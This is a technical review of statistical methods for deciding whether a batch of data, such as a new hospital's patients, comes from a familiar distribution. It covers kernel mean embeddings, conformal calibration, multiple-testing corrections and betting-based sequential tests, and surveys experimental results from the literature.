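The boundary can be wrong because there are too few training distributions or because each has too few samples, and more patients reduce only the second error. Fiedler's formal account of two-stage sampling separates these errors and gives each embedding's error a bound that depends only on the number of samples used to compute that embedding.

The 33 per cent above assumes exact embeddings, which would require an unlimited number of patients from each of the five hospitals. The test batch adds its own sampling error, which affects where the threshold should be set even if the boundary is perfect.

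### A guarantee for new distributions

Li, Xu and colleagues proved a bound on the probability that a new distribution falls outside the enclosing ball. This probability is the false-alarm rate for exact embeddings. The bound applies to a slightly larger ball, with squared radius R² + γ instead of R². With probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of the training distributions,

$$\Pr(\text{new familiar distribution outside}) \;\le\; \nu + \frac{2A}{\gamma\sqrt{M}} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{2M}} ,$$

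where A is a constant that depends on the size of the weights and the embeddings.

The first term covers the training distributions that the fit may exclude. The other two allow for the difference between the M observed distributions and the meta-distribution, and both shrink as M grows. At δ = 0.05, the last term is 0.17 for 50 distributions and 0.01 for about 15,000.

The middle term is harder to make small. Li, Xu and colleagues give no number for A, but even if it were 1, a γ of 0.05 would make this term 5.7 for 50 distributions. Getting it below 1 would take more than 1,600 distributions, and until then the bound is uninformative, since a probability can't exceed 1 anyway. A larger γ lowers the bound but weakens the test. In the example with three training hospitals, γ = 0.05 raises the squared radius from 0.1405 to 0.1905, which puts the sixth hospital, at 0.186, inside the boundary.

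The bound stays the same when the analyst fits the ball to finite datasets instead of exact embeddings. As M grows, the probability that a new distribution falls inside the unenlarged ball tends to at least 1 − ν, even if the number of samples per distribution stays fixed and the embeddings therefore never become accurate. A plausible explanation is that sampling errors scatter the training points more widely than the true embeddings, which makes the ball too large.

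The result applies to the new distribution's true embedding, but the test uses an estimate from n patients. The guarantee therefore supports the method in principle, but a hospital deciding whether to trust an alarm can't use it to set a threshold.

### What the experiments measured

The experiments by Li, Xu and colleagues test the quality of decisions, not the rate of false alarms. In the main one, a retailer orders two products before knowing the demand for them. Each source of past data is a two-dimensional Gaussian with a random mean and covariance. The retailer chooses the order with the lowest worst-case cost over all distributions in the ball, with ν chosen on a validation set. The order is then tested on 100 new distributions from the same meta-distribution, with 10,000 samples from each. The table compares its average cost with that of two alternatives, and a negative cost is a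 profit.

| Sources and samples per source | Pool all data | Worst case over all mixtures of the sources | Worst case over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 sources, 30–100 samples | 42.37 | 35.00 | 35.26 |
| 2 sources, 200–500 samples | 39.93 | 14.04 | 7.53 |
| 20 sources, 30–100 samples | 19.68 | −4.92 | −18.35 |
| 20 sources, 200–500 samples | 8.25 | −18.04 | −20.66 |

Increasing the number of small sources from two to 20 improved the ball's result by 54, while keeping two sources but making them larger improved it by 28. With 20 sources, larger samples improved it by only 2. This fits the view that the number of sources matters more than the number of samples from each, at least when each source has at least 30 samples.

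Li, Xu and colleagues also used real data, leaving out one source at a time. With sales of five coffee products, the ball gave the lowest average cost for four of them. With nine sets of exchange-traded funds, it gave the best ratio of return to risk in seven. On the set that tracked small companies, it came fourth of five methods, with a ratio of 0.060 against 0.100 for the best. In both studies they picked the settings with the best overall performance, which probably makes all the methods look better than they are. They did not report how often a left-out source fell outside the ball, so the false-alarm rate remains untested on these data.

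### Calibrating on held-out distributions

A more practical way to set the threshold is to hold entire familiar distributions out of the fit and see how they score. This is a form of conformal prediction, a family of methods that rank scores to convert them into error rates.

1. Set aside k of the training distributions at random, and fit the boundary to the rest.
2. Draw one batch of n samples from each held-out distribution, where n is the size of the test batch.
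3. Compute the score of each of these batches, for instance its squared distance from the centre of the ball.
4. Compute the test batch's score $s_{\text{test}}$ in the same way and rank it among the others:

$$p = \frac{1 + \#\{\,i : s_i \ge s_{\text{test}}\,\}}{k + 1} .$$

5. Raise an alarm if p is at most the chosen level α.

The method assumes exchangeability, meaning that if the test batch is familiar, the k + 1 scores are equally likely to occur in any order. Independent draws from one meta-distribution satisfy this assumption. The test batch is then equally likely to take any rank, so it has the highest score with probability 1/(k + 1). The false-alarm rate therefore doesn't depend on the shape of the meta-distribution or the quality of the boundary, although a poor boundary makes the test less likely to detect an unfamiliar batch.

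The smallest possible p is 1/(k + 1), so a test at the 5 per cent level needs at least 19 held-out distributions. With exactly 19, the alarm sounds only if the test batch scores higher than all of them. *Conformal Data Contamination Tests for In-distribution Data Acquisition* (2025) gives limits on both sides for scores without ties:

$$\frac{\lfloor \alpha(k+1) \rfloor}{k+1} \;\le\; \Pr(p \le \alpha) \;\le\; \alpha ,$$

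where the brackets mean rounding down. For 19 distributions both limits are 5 per cent. For 30, the rate is 1/31, or 3.2 per cent, because the alarm still sounds only above the highest score.

The held-out distributions have to be new to every earlier step. If the analyst used them to choose the bandwidth or ν, they will tend to score lower than a new hospital would. Similarly, if the features come from a diagnostic neural network that was trained on a hospital's scans, they may fit that hospital unusually well. Holding that hospital out only when fitting the boundary would then not make it a good substitute for a new hospital.

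### Why more samples cannot replace more distributions

Cutting the records of four spare hospitals into 25 batches each would give 100 calibration scores but only four draws from the meta-distribution. *Distribution-free inference with hierarchical data* (2023) illustrates the problem with students in classrooms. Students in the same class may resemble each other more than students in different classes, so the pooled students are not exchangeable and ordinary conformal prediction loses its guarantee. The guarantee does hold when each group contributes exactly one observation, such as one batch score per hospital.

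Thai and Nguyen (2026), in *How Many Categories Are Enough?*, examined the same problem in factory inspection, where their detector scores images of products for defects. They asked whether a threshold that works on some product categories will work on a new one. When they tried to certify thresholds with only three or four held-out categories, the procedure returned a threshold of zero in all 960 configurations, and at zero the detector never raises an alarm. When they counted images instead of categories as units, they had between 72 and 191 units and could certify a usable threshold in 37 to 60 per cent of cases, depending on the datasets. Those certificates covered new images from the existing mix of categories, but not images from a new category.

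They also calculated how many categories a stronger guarantee requires. The conformal rate of 5 per cent is an average over many possible calibration sets, and an unlucky set can give a much higher one. With 19 held-out hospitals and the threshold at their highest score, the true false-alarm rate exceeds 10 per cent with probability 0.9¹⁹, or about one in seven. To be 95 per cent confident that the rate is at most α, the analyst needs

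$$(1-\alpha)^k \le 0.05 .$$

| Highest acceptable false-alarm rate | Held-out distributions to meet it on average | Held-out distributions to meet it with 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 14 |
| 10% | 9 | 29 |
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |

Thai and Nguyen derive the figures 14, 29 and 59 as minimums for any distribution-free method of their kind, even if no held-out category causes a false alarm. By comparison, the last term in the bound of Li, Xu and colleagues falls to 0.05 only with about 600 distributions. That term has to cover any false-alarm rate, including rates near 50 per cent, where the observed share varies most from one set of distributions to another.

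The guarantee applies only when the calibration data and the normal test data are exchangeable. In another experiment, Thai and Nguyen calibrated the detector on four normal images of each product and set the nominal false-alarm rate at 20 per cent, the lowest that four images allow. After they added noise to the test images of one dataset, 34.1 per cent of the normal ones caused false alarms. The same noise left the rate below 20 per cent on a second dataset, so the direction of the error was hard to predict.

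### When there are few distributions

If there are only 25 hospitals, holding out 19 leaves six for the fit. The analyst can instead treat the test batch as one more member of the collection, leave out each of the M + 1 batches in turn, fit the boundary to the other M, and score the one left out. The test batch's rank among these scores has the same guarantee as before, and a 5 per cent level needs only 19 distributions in total.

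The procedure requires M + 1 fits for every test, which takes little compute for a few dozen distributions. Every batch, including those used to fit the boundary, must be the same size as the test batch, so small test batches also make the boundary less accurate. Thai and Nguyen point out that using the full boundary for the test batch and leave-one-out boundaries only for the training distributions treats the two unequally and so gives only an approximate guarantee.

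With ten hospitals, p cannot fall below 1/11, so no procedure of this kind can raise an alarm at the 5 per cent level. The analyst can accept a false-alarm rate of about 9 per cent or assume a shape for the meta-distribution, such as a Gaussian. Assuming a shape allows a lower nominal rate, but ten hospitals are too few to check whether its tails are right.

### Matching the batch size

Calibration batches have to match the test batch in size because smaller batches lie farther from the centre on average. The expected squared distance of a batch is that of its true embedding plus the sampling error, (1 − ‖μ‖²)/n. In the example with three training hospitals, N(1, 1) lies exactly on the boundary, at a squared distance of 0.1405. For a batch of 50 patients from that hospital, the expected value is

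$$0.1405 + \frac{0.4226}{50} \approx 0.149 ,$$

so on average the batch falls outside a boundary that its own hospital helped to define.

Leaving out the diagonal terms removes this upward shift but not the scatter around the average. For the same 50 patients, the squared distance has a standard deviation of about 0.038, more than four times the shift. The shift and the scatter both depend on n, and calibrating at the right batch size accounts for both without any formula.

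The table shows the size of the effect in the running example. It gives the threshold that produces a 5 per cent false-alarm rate for the ball around the five training hospitals, and the share of the sixth hospital's batches that exceed it. The figures are approximate and apply when the analyst knows the meta-distribution.

| Patients in the batch | Threshold on squared distance | Sixth hospital's batches flagged |
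|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.103 | about a quarter |
| 50 | 0.068 | about four-fifths |
| 100 | 0.056 | 99 per cent |
| Very many | 0.041 | all |

Calibrating on one batch size and testing on another causes errors in either direction. An analyst who calibrates on complete hospital records would choose a threshold near 0.041, which would flag nearly one in five familiar batches of 50. An analyst who calibrates on batches of 20 would choose 0.103. The sixth hospital's true squared distance is 0.078, so a test on a very large batch would never flag that hospital.

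*Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* (2026) makes the same point in theory. If groups are fully exchangeable, their sizes must be exchangeable too, and a batch of 50 among records of 10,000 violates that condition.

If a held-out hospital has more patients than the test batch, the analyst can draw n of its patients at random, where n is the size of the test batch. If some hospitals have fewer than n, the analyst can shrink the test batch to the size of the smallest hospital or leave those hospitals out of the calibration. The analyst should also choose patients the same way for the calibration batches as for the test batch, since patients from consecutive days may be more alike than a random selection.

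If the batch size can be chosen, larger batches help until the sampling error is small compared with the variation between hospitals. In the table, batches of more than 100 patients add little for a change as large as the sixth hospital's. Detecting a subtler change takes more patients, and a change smaller than the ordinary variation between hospitals can't be detected at any batch size.

### Testing many times

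A test with a 5 per cent false-alarm rate gives frequent false alarms if it runs often enough. With one independent test a day for 30 days, the chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{30} \approx 0.79 .$$

Real tests are rarely independent, and the way they depend on each other affects the chance of a false alarm. Suppose 30 familiar hospitals each send one batch, and the analyst compares all of them with the same 19 calibration scores. At least one false alarm occurs if the highest of the 49 scores belongs to one of the 30 new batches, which has a probability of 30/49, or 61 per cent. If instead a single familiar hospital sends a large batch every day for a month, its score hardly changes, so the chance of any alarm that month is not much above 5 per cent. For the same reason, repeating the test does little to show whether the first alarm was false.

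The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the overall significance level by the number of tests. For 30 tests and an overall level of 5 per cent, each test has a level of 0.17 per cent. This keeps the chance of any false alarm to at most 5 per cent, even if the tests are dependent, but conformal calibration then needs at least 599 held-out distributions.

The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less demanding because it controls a different quantity, the expected share of false alarms among all alarms. With m batches and a tolerated share q:

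1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Find the largest position i at which the p-value is at most iq/m.
3. Raise an alarm for that batch and all those before it.

According to *Calibrated Order-Randomized Rosenblatt Tests* (2026), the procedure remains valid for conformal p-values that share a calibration set, because they are positively dependent in a suitable way. The familiar test batches and the calibration data must be independent. According to the paper, the size of the calibration set is also a serious limit when unfamiliar cases are rare. With 30 batches and q = 0.1, a single unfamiliar hospital needs a p-value of at most 0.0033, which requires at least 299 held-out distributions. If ten of the 30 are unfamiliar, the limit for the tenth-smallest p-value is 0.033, and 29 held-out distributions are enough.

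### Sequential tests based on betting

Analysts also repeat tests when data arrive gradually and they check after every few patients. An ordinary MMD test keeps its false-alarm rate only if the sample size is fixed in advance. An analyst who tests at 50, 100 and 150 patients, stopping at the first rejection, has three chances to raise a false alarm. *Bet Imaginatively, not Historically in Independent-Data Sequential Testing* (2026) contrasts fixed-sample tests with "anytime valid" ones, whose error rate holds across all sample sizes at once.

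Shekhar and Ramdas (2021), in *Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing by Betting*, built a test of this type from the MMD. An imaginary gambler starts with one unit of money and bets against the claim that two streams of data have the same distribution. At step t, one new value $X_t$ arrives from the first stream and one new value $Y_t$ from the second, and the gambler's wealth changes to

$$W_t = W_{t-1}\,\big(1 + \lambda_t\,[\,g_t(X_t) - g_t(Y_t)\,]\big) .$$

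Here $g_t$ is a function with values between −½ and ½, and $\lambda_t$ is the size of the bet. The gambler must choose both before seeing the new pair. In the MMD version, $g_t$ is an estimate, based on earlier pairs, of the RKHS function whose average differs most between the streams.

If the distributions are equal, the bracket averages zero and the bet is fair. A gambler making fair bets is unlikely to become rich, and Ville's inequality puts a number on this:

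$$\Pr(W_t \ge 1/\alpha \ \text{for some } t) \le \alpha .$$

At the 5 per cent level, the analyst rejects equality as soon as the wealth reaches 20. The analyst can check the wealth as often as they like without raising the false-alarm rate above 5 per cent. If the distributions differ, the gambler learns to make profitable bets and the wealth tends to grow exponentially. At 10 per cent growth per pair, it passes 20 after 32 pairs. The test takes less computation than the usual MMD test because it needs no random shuffling. It relies on a bounded kernel, as *Sequential Kernelized Stein Discrepancy* (2024) notes. The Gaussian kernel is bounded.

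However, this is still a test of equality, so with enough data it will reject familiar hospitals too. It is better suited to checking whether one hospital has changed since an earlier period.

Betting can also test whole distributions. As each new hospital joins, the analyst ranks its score among those of the held-out hospitals and any that joined earlier. If all the hospitals are familiar, the p-values are independent and close to uniform, so multiplying the wealth by $1/(2\sqrt{p})$ each time does not increase it on average. A hospital that scores higher than all 19 before it has p = 1/20 and multiplies the wealth by 2.24, while one in the middle of the range multiplies it by 0.71. Since one extreme hospital is not enough to raise the wealth to 20, this version detects a lasting change in the kind of hospital that joins but will miss an isolated case.

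An analyst monitoring a single hospital over a long period can use both approaches. The analyst first applies the conformal test to an initial batch to decide whether the hospital is familiar. If the batch passes, a sequential MMD test compares later patients with a separate set of patients from the same initial period. Limiting each test's chance of a false alarm to 2.5 per cent keeps the total chance at or below 5 per cent. The conformal test then needs at least 39 held-out distributions, and the sequential test rejects when its wealth reaches 40.

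## How well the detectors have worked in experiments

A direct trial of the test would fit a boundary to datasets from many familiar sources, then score new batches from both unfamiliar sources and familiar ones left out of the fit. For the hospital with a diagnostic network, the samples would be the network's features. None of the experiments in this section does all of this. Researchers have mostly used the OCSMM and its closest rivals to search fixed collections for unusual groups. The experiments with modern neural networks use other detectors or compare the batch with a single reference sample.

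Most of the results are AUROC values, which here measure how well a detector ranks groups of inputs rather than single inputs. AUROC is computed without a threshold, so a high value does not guarantee the intended false-alarm rate in use.

### Artificial groups with ordinary members

Muandet and Schölkopf first tested the OCSMM on artificial data. They drew 20 normal groups of 100 points from two-dimensional Gaussians with different centres but the same elongated shape, and moved one group away from the rest. They added two anomalous groups with the shape rotated by 60 degrees. An ordinary one-class support vector machine, given only the average of each group, found only groups that lay far from the others. The OCSMM also found groups with an unusual shape.

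This success is surprising given the bandwidth described, the median distance between points. If the centres fill the unit square, the squared bandwidth is about 0.3. For two groups with the same centre, the closed form for Gaussians then gives an inner product only 0.1 per cent lower when one group is rotated than when both are normal. The groups' positions affect the inner product far more, so the rotated groups may have stood out partly because of where they lay, and one random dataset is not enough to tell whether they did.

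In another experiment, every group mixed points from the same four clusters. The 47 normal groups had about 300 points each, and 64 per cent of a group's points came from either the second or the third cluster. In three anomalous groups, 61 per cent came from the first cluster, which supplied only 22 per cent of a normal group. The OCSMM found the anomalous groups even though every individual point was ordinary.

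The test should detect this type of change, but the example is easier than it looks, because comparing the group averages would probably have been enough to find the anomalous groups. The two kinds of normal group have averages at (0.53, −0.72) and (−0.08, 0.50), whereas the anomalous groups average (−0.28, −0.42). The anomalous average is at least 0.86 from either normal average, which is more than ten times the sampling error of an average over 300 points.

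### Galaxies and Higgs bosons

On more realistic data, Muandet and Schölkopf compared the OCSMM with four other detectors. Two used a group's distance to its nearest groups, one measuring the distance between distributions with the L2 divergence and the other with the Rényi divergence. The third, the Multinomial Genre Model, assumes that each group is a mixture of Gaussians and flags improbable mixtures. The fourth was a one-class support vector machine applied to group averages.

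The galaxy data came from the Sloan Digital Sky Survey and contained 505 clusters of about 10 to 15 galaxies, each described by four numbers. The researchers added 50 artificial clusters made of real galaxies chosen at random, so only the combinations were artificial. Over ten repetitions, the detector that used only averages failed, while the OCSMM and the Rényi detector had the highest AUROC. The Rényi detector also had the best average precision, a measure that gives more weight to the top of the ranking, and the OCSMM did about as well on it as the remaining group detectors.

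Galaxies in a real cluster probably resemble each other more than randomly chosen ones do. If so, the artificial clusters have too much variety, and the experiment provides little evidence about batches with too little variety, like the sixth hospital's.

The simulated collision data consisted of 120 groups of 200 to 500 particles, with each particle described by its momentum in three directions, energy and mass. A hundred groups contained only background collisions, and the other 20 also contained some that produced a Higgs boson. The signal depends on the boson's mass, so the researchers repeated the experiment for four masses.

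| Higgs mass (GeV) | Best AUROC of the five detectors | Second best | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.51 |
| 115 | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.53 |
| 135 | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 150 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.59 |

According to Muandet and Schölkopf, the OCSMM and the nearest-neighbour detectors performed similarly and did better than the Multinomial Genre Model, while the detector that used averages failed again. With 20 anomalous groups and 100 normal ones, an AUROC of 0.72 has a standard error of about 0.07, which is larger than the gap between the best and second-best detectors at any mass. The error in the differences between detectors is smaller because they all scored the same groups, but it is probably still too large to show which detector was best.

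Even the best AUROCs, 0.71 to 0.82, correspond to detecting only 19 to 36 per cent of the anomalous groups at a 5 per cent false-alarm rate, assuming that the scores of normal and anomalous groups are Gaussian with equal spread. Detecting these Higgs bosons is therefore roughly as hard as recognising the sixth hospital from 20 patients, where the ball around the five training hospitals succeeds about a quarter of the time.

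Muandet and Schölkopf tried nine values of ν for the OCSMM and five neighbourhood sizes for the nearest-neighbour detectors, then reported the best result for each method. The published scores therefore overstate how well every method would work in practice, where an analyst has no labelled anomalies to tune on.

On the other hand, the collection they searched included the anomalies, which made up a sixth of the collision groups. An analyst who fits the boundary only to data from familiar hospitals avoids this contamination, so detection should be somewhat easier.

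### Later comparisons with the OCSMM

Ting and colleagues compared their two-level isolation detector with the OCSMM on 11 datasets. The table gives the AUROC for eight of them. The other three are variants of the galaxy and handwritten-digit data, and the two methods rank the same way on them. The last column gives results for a per-sample detector, which they included to check that the anomalies were hard to find one point at a time.

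| Dataset | Groups (anomalous) | Isolation detector | OCSMM | Per-sample detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Galaxy clusters | 505 (10) | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.63 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST_4 | 2,971 (50) | 0.99 | 0.78 | 0.54 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST_8 | 2,975 (50) | 0.97 | 0.81 | 0.55 |
| Forest cover | 2,010 (10) | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.48 |
| Speakers | 4,505 (5) | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Gaussians, 100 points each | 3,000 (30) | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.67 |
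| Gaussians, 1,000 points each | 1,040 (40) | 1.00 | no result | 0.70 |
| Gaussian mixtures, 1,000 points each | 1,040 (40) | 0.99 | no result | 0.64 |

The OCSMM beat the per-sample detector on every dataset it completed, which supports testing groups as a whole. The isolation detector beat the OCSMM every time, and a test across all the datasets found the difference significant at the 5 per cent level. Some individual differences mean little, such as the 0.02 difference in AUROC on the speaker data, where each AUROC has a standard error of about 0.13 because there are only five anomalous groups. The largest gains are on handwritten digits, where each group has about nine points with 324 attributes each.

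As in the earlier experiments, the researchers searched over settings, trying 12 values for the number of centres in the isolation kernel and 11 bandwidths for the Gaussian kernel. The AUROC values are therefore probably higher than a user would get when choosing settings without labels.

A kernel that works well with one boundary may work poorly with another. When Ting and colleagues replaced the OCSMM's Gaussian kernel with the isolation kernel, its AUROC fell on all nine datasets that the ordinary OCSMM had completed. On the galaxy data, for example, it fell from 0.97 to 0.73. They attribute this to how the isolation kernel arranges whole datasets. A half-space works well if the normal groups lie far from the origin and the anomalies closer to it, which is not the case for these embeddings. Replacing the isolation kernel with Gaussian kernels in a two-level detector also worked poorly,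 giving an AUROC of 0.56 on the galaxies, although the detector used a landmark approximation that may explain part of the loss.

On the two datasets with a million points, the isolation detector took one hour, but the OCSMM, which compared every pair of points, did not finish within 24 hours.

In another experiment, the normal groups formed a dense cluster and a sparse one. Most of the OCSMM's 50 highest-ranked anomalies came from the sparse cluster, while the isolation detector's were split more evenly between the two. This suggests that the OCSMM may raise more false alarms for rare but familiar kinds of hospital.

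Wang, Ting and Shang (2023) apply the isolation kernel to GPS routes in *A principled distributional approach to trajectory similarity measurement*, treating the positions on each route as one dataset. They report that it performs as well as or better than existing distance measures and deep learning methods. The method assumes that the positions on a route are independent draws, which is clearly untrue of a moving vehicle, so the embedding can apparently be useful even when that assumption fails. The method also ignores direction of travel unless time is included as a feature.

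Chalapathy, Toth and Chawla (2018), in *Group Anomaly Detection using Deep Generative Models*, added neural networks to the comparison. They treated each photograph as a group of visual features and looked for rotated cats, images that mixed cats with dogs, and scenes stitched together from different places. They describe their own detectors, which were autoencoders (networks that compress data and reconstruct them), as effective and robust. The OCSMM relied on separate, hand-designed image features, so the comparison with it does not test the detectors alone. However, the OCSMM had one advantage, because the researchers set ν to the true share of anomalies, which a user would not know.

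### Batch summaries from a neural network

In *Towards Context-Aware Domain Generalization*, Müller, Kühmichel and colleagues (2023) give the clearest comparison between testing a set and testing single inputs. They trained a network that receives an input together with a set of other inputs from the same source. The network's set encoder turns each member of the set into a vector and averages the vectors into a summary. This is close to a mean embedding, except that the network learns the features instead of taking them from a fixed kernel. To detect a new source, they measured the distance from a set's summary to its nearest neighbours in the training data. They also computed the same kind of distance from the features of single inputs.

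Their main image experiment uses Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits on coloured backgrounds. The task is to tell digits below 5 from the rest, but a quarter of the labels do not match the digit's shape. In the two training environments, the colour agrees with the label 90 and 80 per cent of the time, so a standard model learns to rely on colour. In a third environment, the colour agrees only 10 per cent of the time, and the standard model fails. A model that uses only shape is less accurate in the training environments but works in all three. The researchers used the novelty score to switch between the two models.

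| Model | Accuracy in the training environments | Accuracy in the third environment |
|---|---|---|
| Standard model | 84.6% | 10.2% |
| Shape-only model | 72.8% | 73.1% |
| Switching by the score of a set | 84.1% | 73.1% |
| Switching by the score of a single image | 84.0% | 14.0% |

Switching was nearly as accurate as the better model in both situations when it used sets of 1,024 images, but it was almost useless with single images. Its 14.0 per cent accuracy with single images is consistent with switching to the shape-only model for about 6 per cent of the images in the third environment. The threshold flagged about 5 per cent of familiar images, so the single-image detector was barely better than chance.

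Every combination of colour and digit occurs in all three environments, and only the proportions change. The colour matches the shape in 70 and 65 per cent of images in the two training environments but in 30 per cent of images in the third. A single image is therefore almost no evidence of the change, but with 1,024 images the gap between 65 and 30 per cent is more than 20 standard errors. An ideal detector would need only about 20 images, for which the gap is still 3.3 standard errors, so the experiment does not show how well the set encoder handles small batches or subtle changes.

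The experiment by Müller and colleagues also did not test how often the detector raises false alarms on new but harmless environments. They set the threshold at the 95th percentile of scores from the two familiar environments, so the score of a new, harmless environment in which the colour agreed with the label 70 per cent of the time might also have exceeded it.

In a second experiment, the researchers trained the network to predict hourly bike rentals from weather data in three seasons and treated winter as the new source. The network's mean squared error rose from 2.09 on the familiar seasons to 5.7 in winter, so an alarm would have been useful. The set score separated winter from the familiar seasons perfectly, with an AUROC of 1.00, compared with 0.58 for the score of a single input. However, the experiment tested only one unfamiliar source, and winter is so distinctive that the average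 temperature of a batch might have identified it just as well.

A set of samples is less useful when each sample is enough to identify its environment. Müller and colleagues also trained classifiers to predict an input's environment, either from the input alone or from the input and a set of samples from the same environment.

| Data | Set size | Accuracy from one input | Accuracy with a set |
|---|---|---|---|
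| Artificial images with overlapping background colours | 128 | 44–50% | 98–100% |
| OfficeHome, pictures of everyday objects | 4 | 86% | 98% |
| PACS, pictures in different artistic styles | 4 | 99.7% | 100% |

For OfficeHome and PACS, the researchers used features from CLIP, a large pretrained network. With these features, a single picture is nearly always enough to identify its style in PACS. If features from large networks also distinguish hospitals this easily, a per-sample detector might detect many unfamiliar hospitals without a batch. But these classifiers were trained on every environment they had to identify, so their accuracy does not show that they would detect a new one.

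### Two-sample tests on shifted images

Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018), in *Failing Loudly*, give the most detailed results on how the type of change and the number of samples affect detection. They altered test images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 in ten ways, generally with 10, 50 or 100 per cent of the images affected, and tested whether the altered data had the same distribution as unaltered data. They used a 5 per cent significance level and repeated each test on five random splits.

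The study compared an MMD test, which used a Gaussian kernel and the median bandwidth, with Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests run on each feature separately with a Bonferroni correction. The next table gives the share of shifts that each method detected, averaged over all types of change, for batches of 100 and 1,000 images.

| Features | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
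|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pixels | 36% | 54% | 28% | 55% |
| 32 principal components | 36% | 54% | 38% | 55% |
| Autoencoder with random weights | 33% | 56% | 43% | 61% |
| Trained autoencoder | 38% | 55% | 38% | 59% |
| Class probabilities from a trained classifier | 47% | 70% | 35% | 50% |

The best combination overall was separate Kolmogorov–Smirnov tests on the classifier's probabilities, which a hospital with a diagnostic model already has. With the MMD, however, the same probabilities gave the lowest detection rate of any features at 1,000 images, and an untrained autoencoder did best. This may be because a confident classifier gives most classes probabilities near zero. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test uses only the order of the values, so it can detect a change from 0.001 to 0.01, whereas a Gaussian kernel with the median bandwidth treats those values as almost equal. If so, logits or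 hidden features should work better than probabilities with mean embeddings.

The type of change mattered even more than the features. The following table uses the best features for each test.

| Change to the images | Separate tests, 100 images | Separate tests, 1,000 images | MMD, 100 images | MMD, 1,000 images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slight noise | 3% | 10% | 3% | 7% |
| Strong noise | 63% | 87% | 70% | 100% |
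| Slight rotation, translation and zoom | 30% | 70% | 30% | 63% |
| Strong rotation, translation and zoom | 70% | 97% | 47% | 87% |
| Adversarial changes, designed to fool the classifier | 43% | 83% | 27% | 40% |
| Fewer images of one class | 7% | 40% | 13% | 30% |
| Only one class left, with some images altered | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Removing some images of one class resembles what happens in a hospital when one kind of patient becomes rare. Even with 1,000 images, the detectors found this change in less than half the tests. That average includes tests in which only a tenth of the class was missing, about 1 per cent of the whole batch, which helps explain the low rate.

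Detection rates also fell when shifts affected fewer of the images. With 1,000 images, the MMD test detected 78 per cent of shifts that affected every image, 60 per cent of those that affected half and 44 per cent of those that affected a tenth. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that an outlier detector may work better when only a tenth of the images change.

These rates are probably optimistic for a one-class test with the same features and batch sizes, because its boundary must also allow for ordinary differences between hospitals.

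Rabanser and colleagues also tested a way to tell harmful shifts from harmless ones. They trained a second classifier to distinguish the new images from the old ones, selected the images it most confidently identified as new, and checked the original model's accuracy on their true labels. This worked in their experiments. It still required labels, but for 100 to 1,000 times fewer images than the full sample contained.

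In one experiment, researchers trained a classifier on COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects from many angles. They used views from 0 to 175 degrees for training and views from 180 to 355 degrees for testing. The shift tests detected the difference, but it was harmless because the classifier remained accurate. When the researchers instead divided the angles at random between the training and test sets, the shift tests found no difference.

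The test also detected a shift between MNIST's official training and test images, although the split is supposed to be random. The main difference was in the digit 6, which leans slightly to the right in the training images and has a more open shape in the test images. A separate comparison of the sixes gave a p-value of 2.7 × 10⁻¹⁰, but the check on labelled images classed the shift as harmless.

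## Shifts the test misses

A batch from an unfamiliar source can pass the test for several reasons. The inputs may not have changed, or the features may discard the change before the analyst computes an embedding. Sampling error may also hide the change, or the boundary may be loose enough to include the batch's embedding.

### Changed labels

The test embeds only inputs, so it can't detect a change in the correct answers for those inputs. Suppose patients at the middle hospital are sick if their measurement exceeds 0. At a new hospital the measurements also follow N(0, 1), but the laboratory uses a different assay, and only values above 0.5 indicate disease. A diagnostic model that still uses 0 as its threshold is wrong about the 19 per cent of patients between 0 and 0.5. The two hospitals' measurements have identical embeddings, so changing the kernel, boundary or batch size won't reveal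 the problem. The first sign is usually a fall in accuracy once the patients' outcomes arrive.

The remedy is to embed pairs of inputs and labels, for instance with the kernel

$$k\big((x, y), (x', y')\big) = k(x, x') \cdot \mathbf{1}[y = y'] ,$$

which counts two patients as similar only if their labels match. In the example, the squared MMD between the two hospitals rises from 0 to 0.072, slightly more than the 0.061 between the middle hospital and the sixth. Muandet and colleagues also describe an embedding of the labels given the inputs, but this is a whole family of points, one for each input value. The embedding of pairs is a single point, so the analyst can fit a ball or half-space as before.

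The drawback is that someone has to label the test batch. Once labels are available, comparing them with the model's answers may be enough. A random sample of 20 patients from the new hospital would have a 99 per cent chance of including at least one of the model's errors. A real model also makes errors at familiar hospitals, so the comparison would need more than 20 labels.

### Features that discard the shift

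Sometimes the inputs do change, but the network's features hardly respond. Yang, Kar and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Class Subspace*, call this domain-sensitivity collapse. A network that learns to tell tissue types apart on microscope slides has no reason to represent what all the slides have in common, such as their staining. Training therefore concentrates the features in the few directions that separate the classes. The effective rank measures how many directions remain in use:

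$$r = \exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \log p_i\Big),$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the features' total variance in direction i. On colon tissue with six training classes, a network with 2,048 features had an effective rank of only 5.2. In six of the eight datasets that Yang and colleagues studied, the effective rank was close to the number of classes.

They then measured how well the Mahalanobis score separated familiar from unfamiliar images. The table shows the share of familiar images wrongly flagged at a threshold that catches 95 per cent of the unfamiliar ones, so lower is better.

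| Features | Images from a different domain | New classes from the same domain |
|---|---|---|
| Network with ordinary training | 25.6% | 70.1% |
| DINOv2, a general-purpose network trained without labels | 1.1% | 81.2% |
| Network trained with DINOv2 as a teacher | 13.9% | 59.1% |

For the last row, the researchers took DINOv2's features and removed the directions that separate the classes. They then trained the diagnostic network to predict what was left, in addition to its normal task. DINOv2 isn't needed after training, so the method adds no computation in use. However, it requires retraining the network, and accuracy fell by 4.1 percentage points on one dataset of yoga poses. The benefit was also small when the network being trained was a copy of DINOv2.

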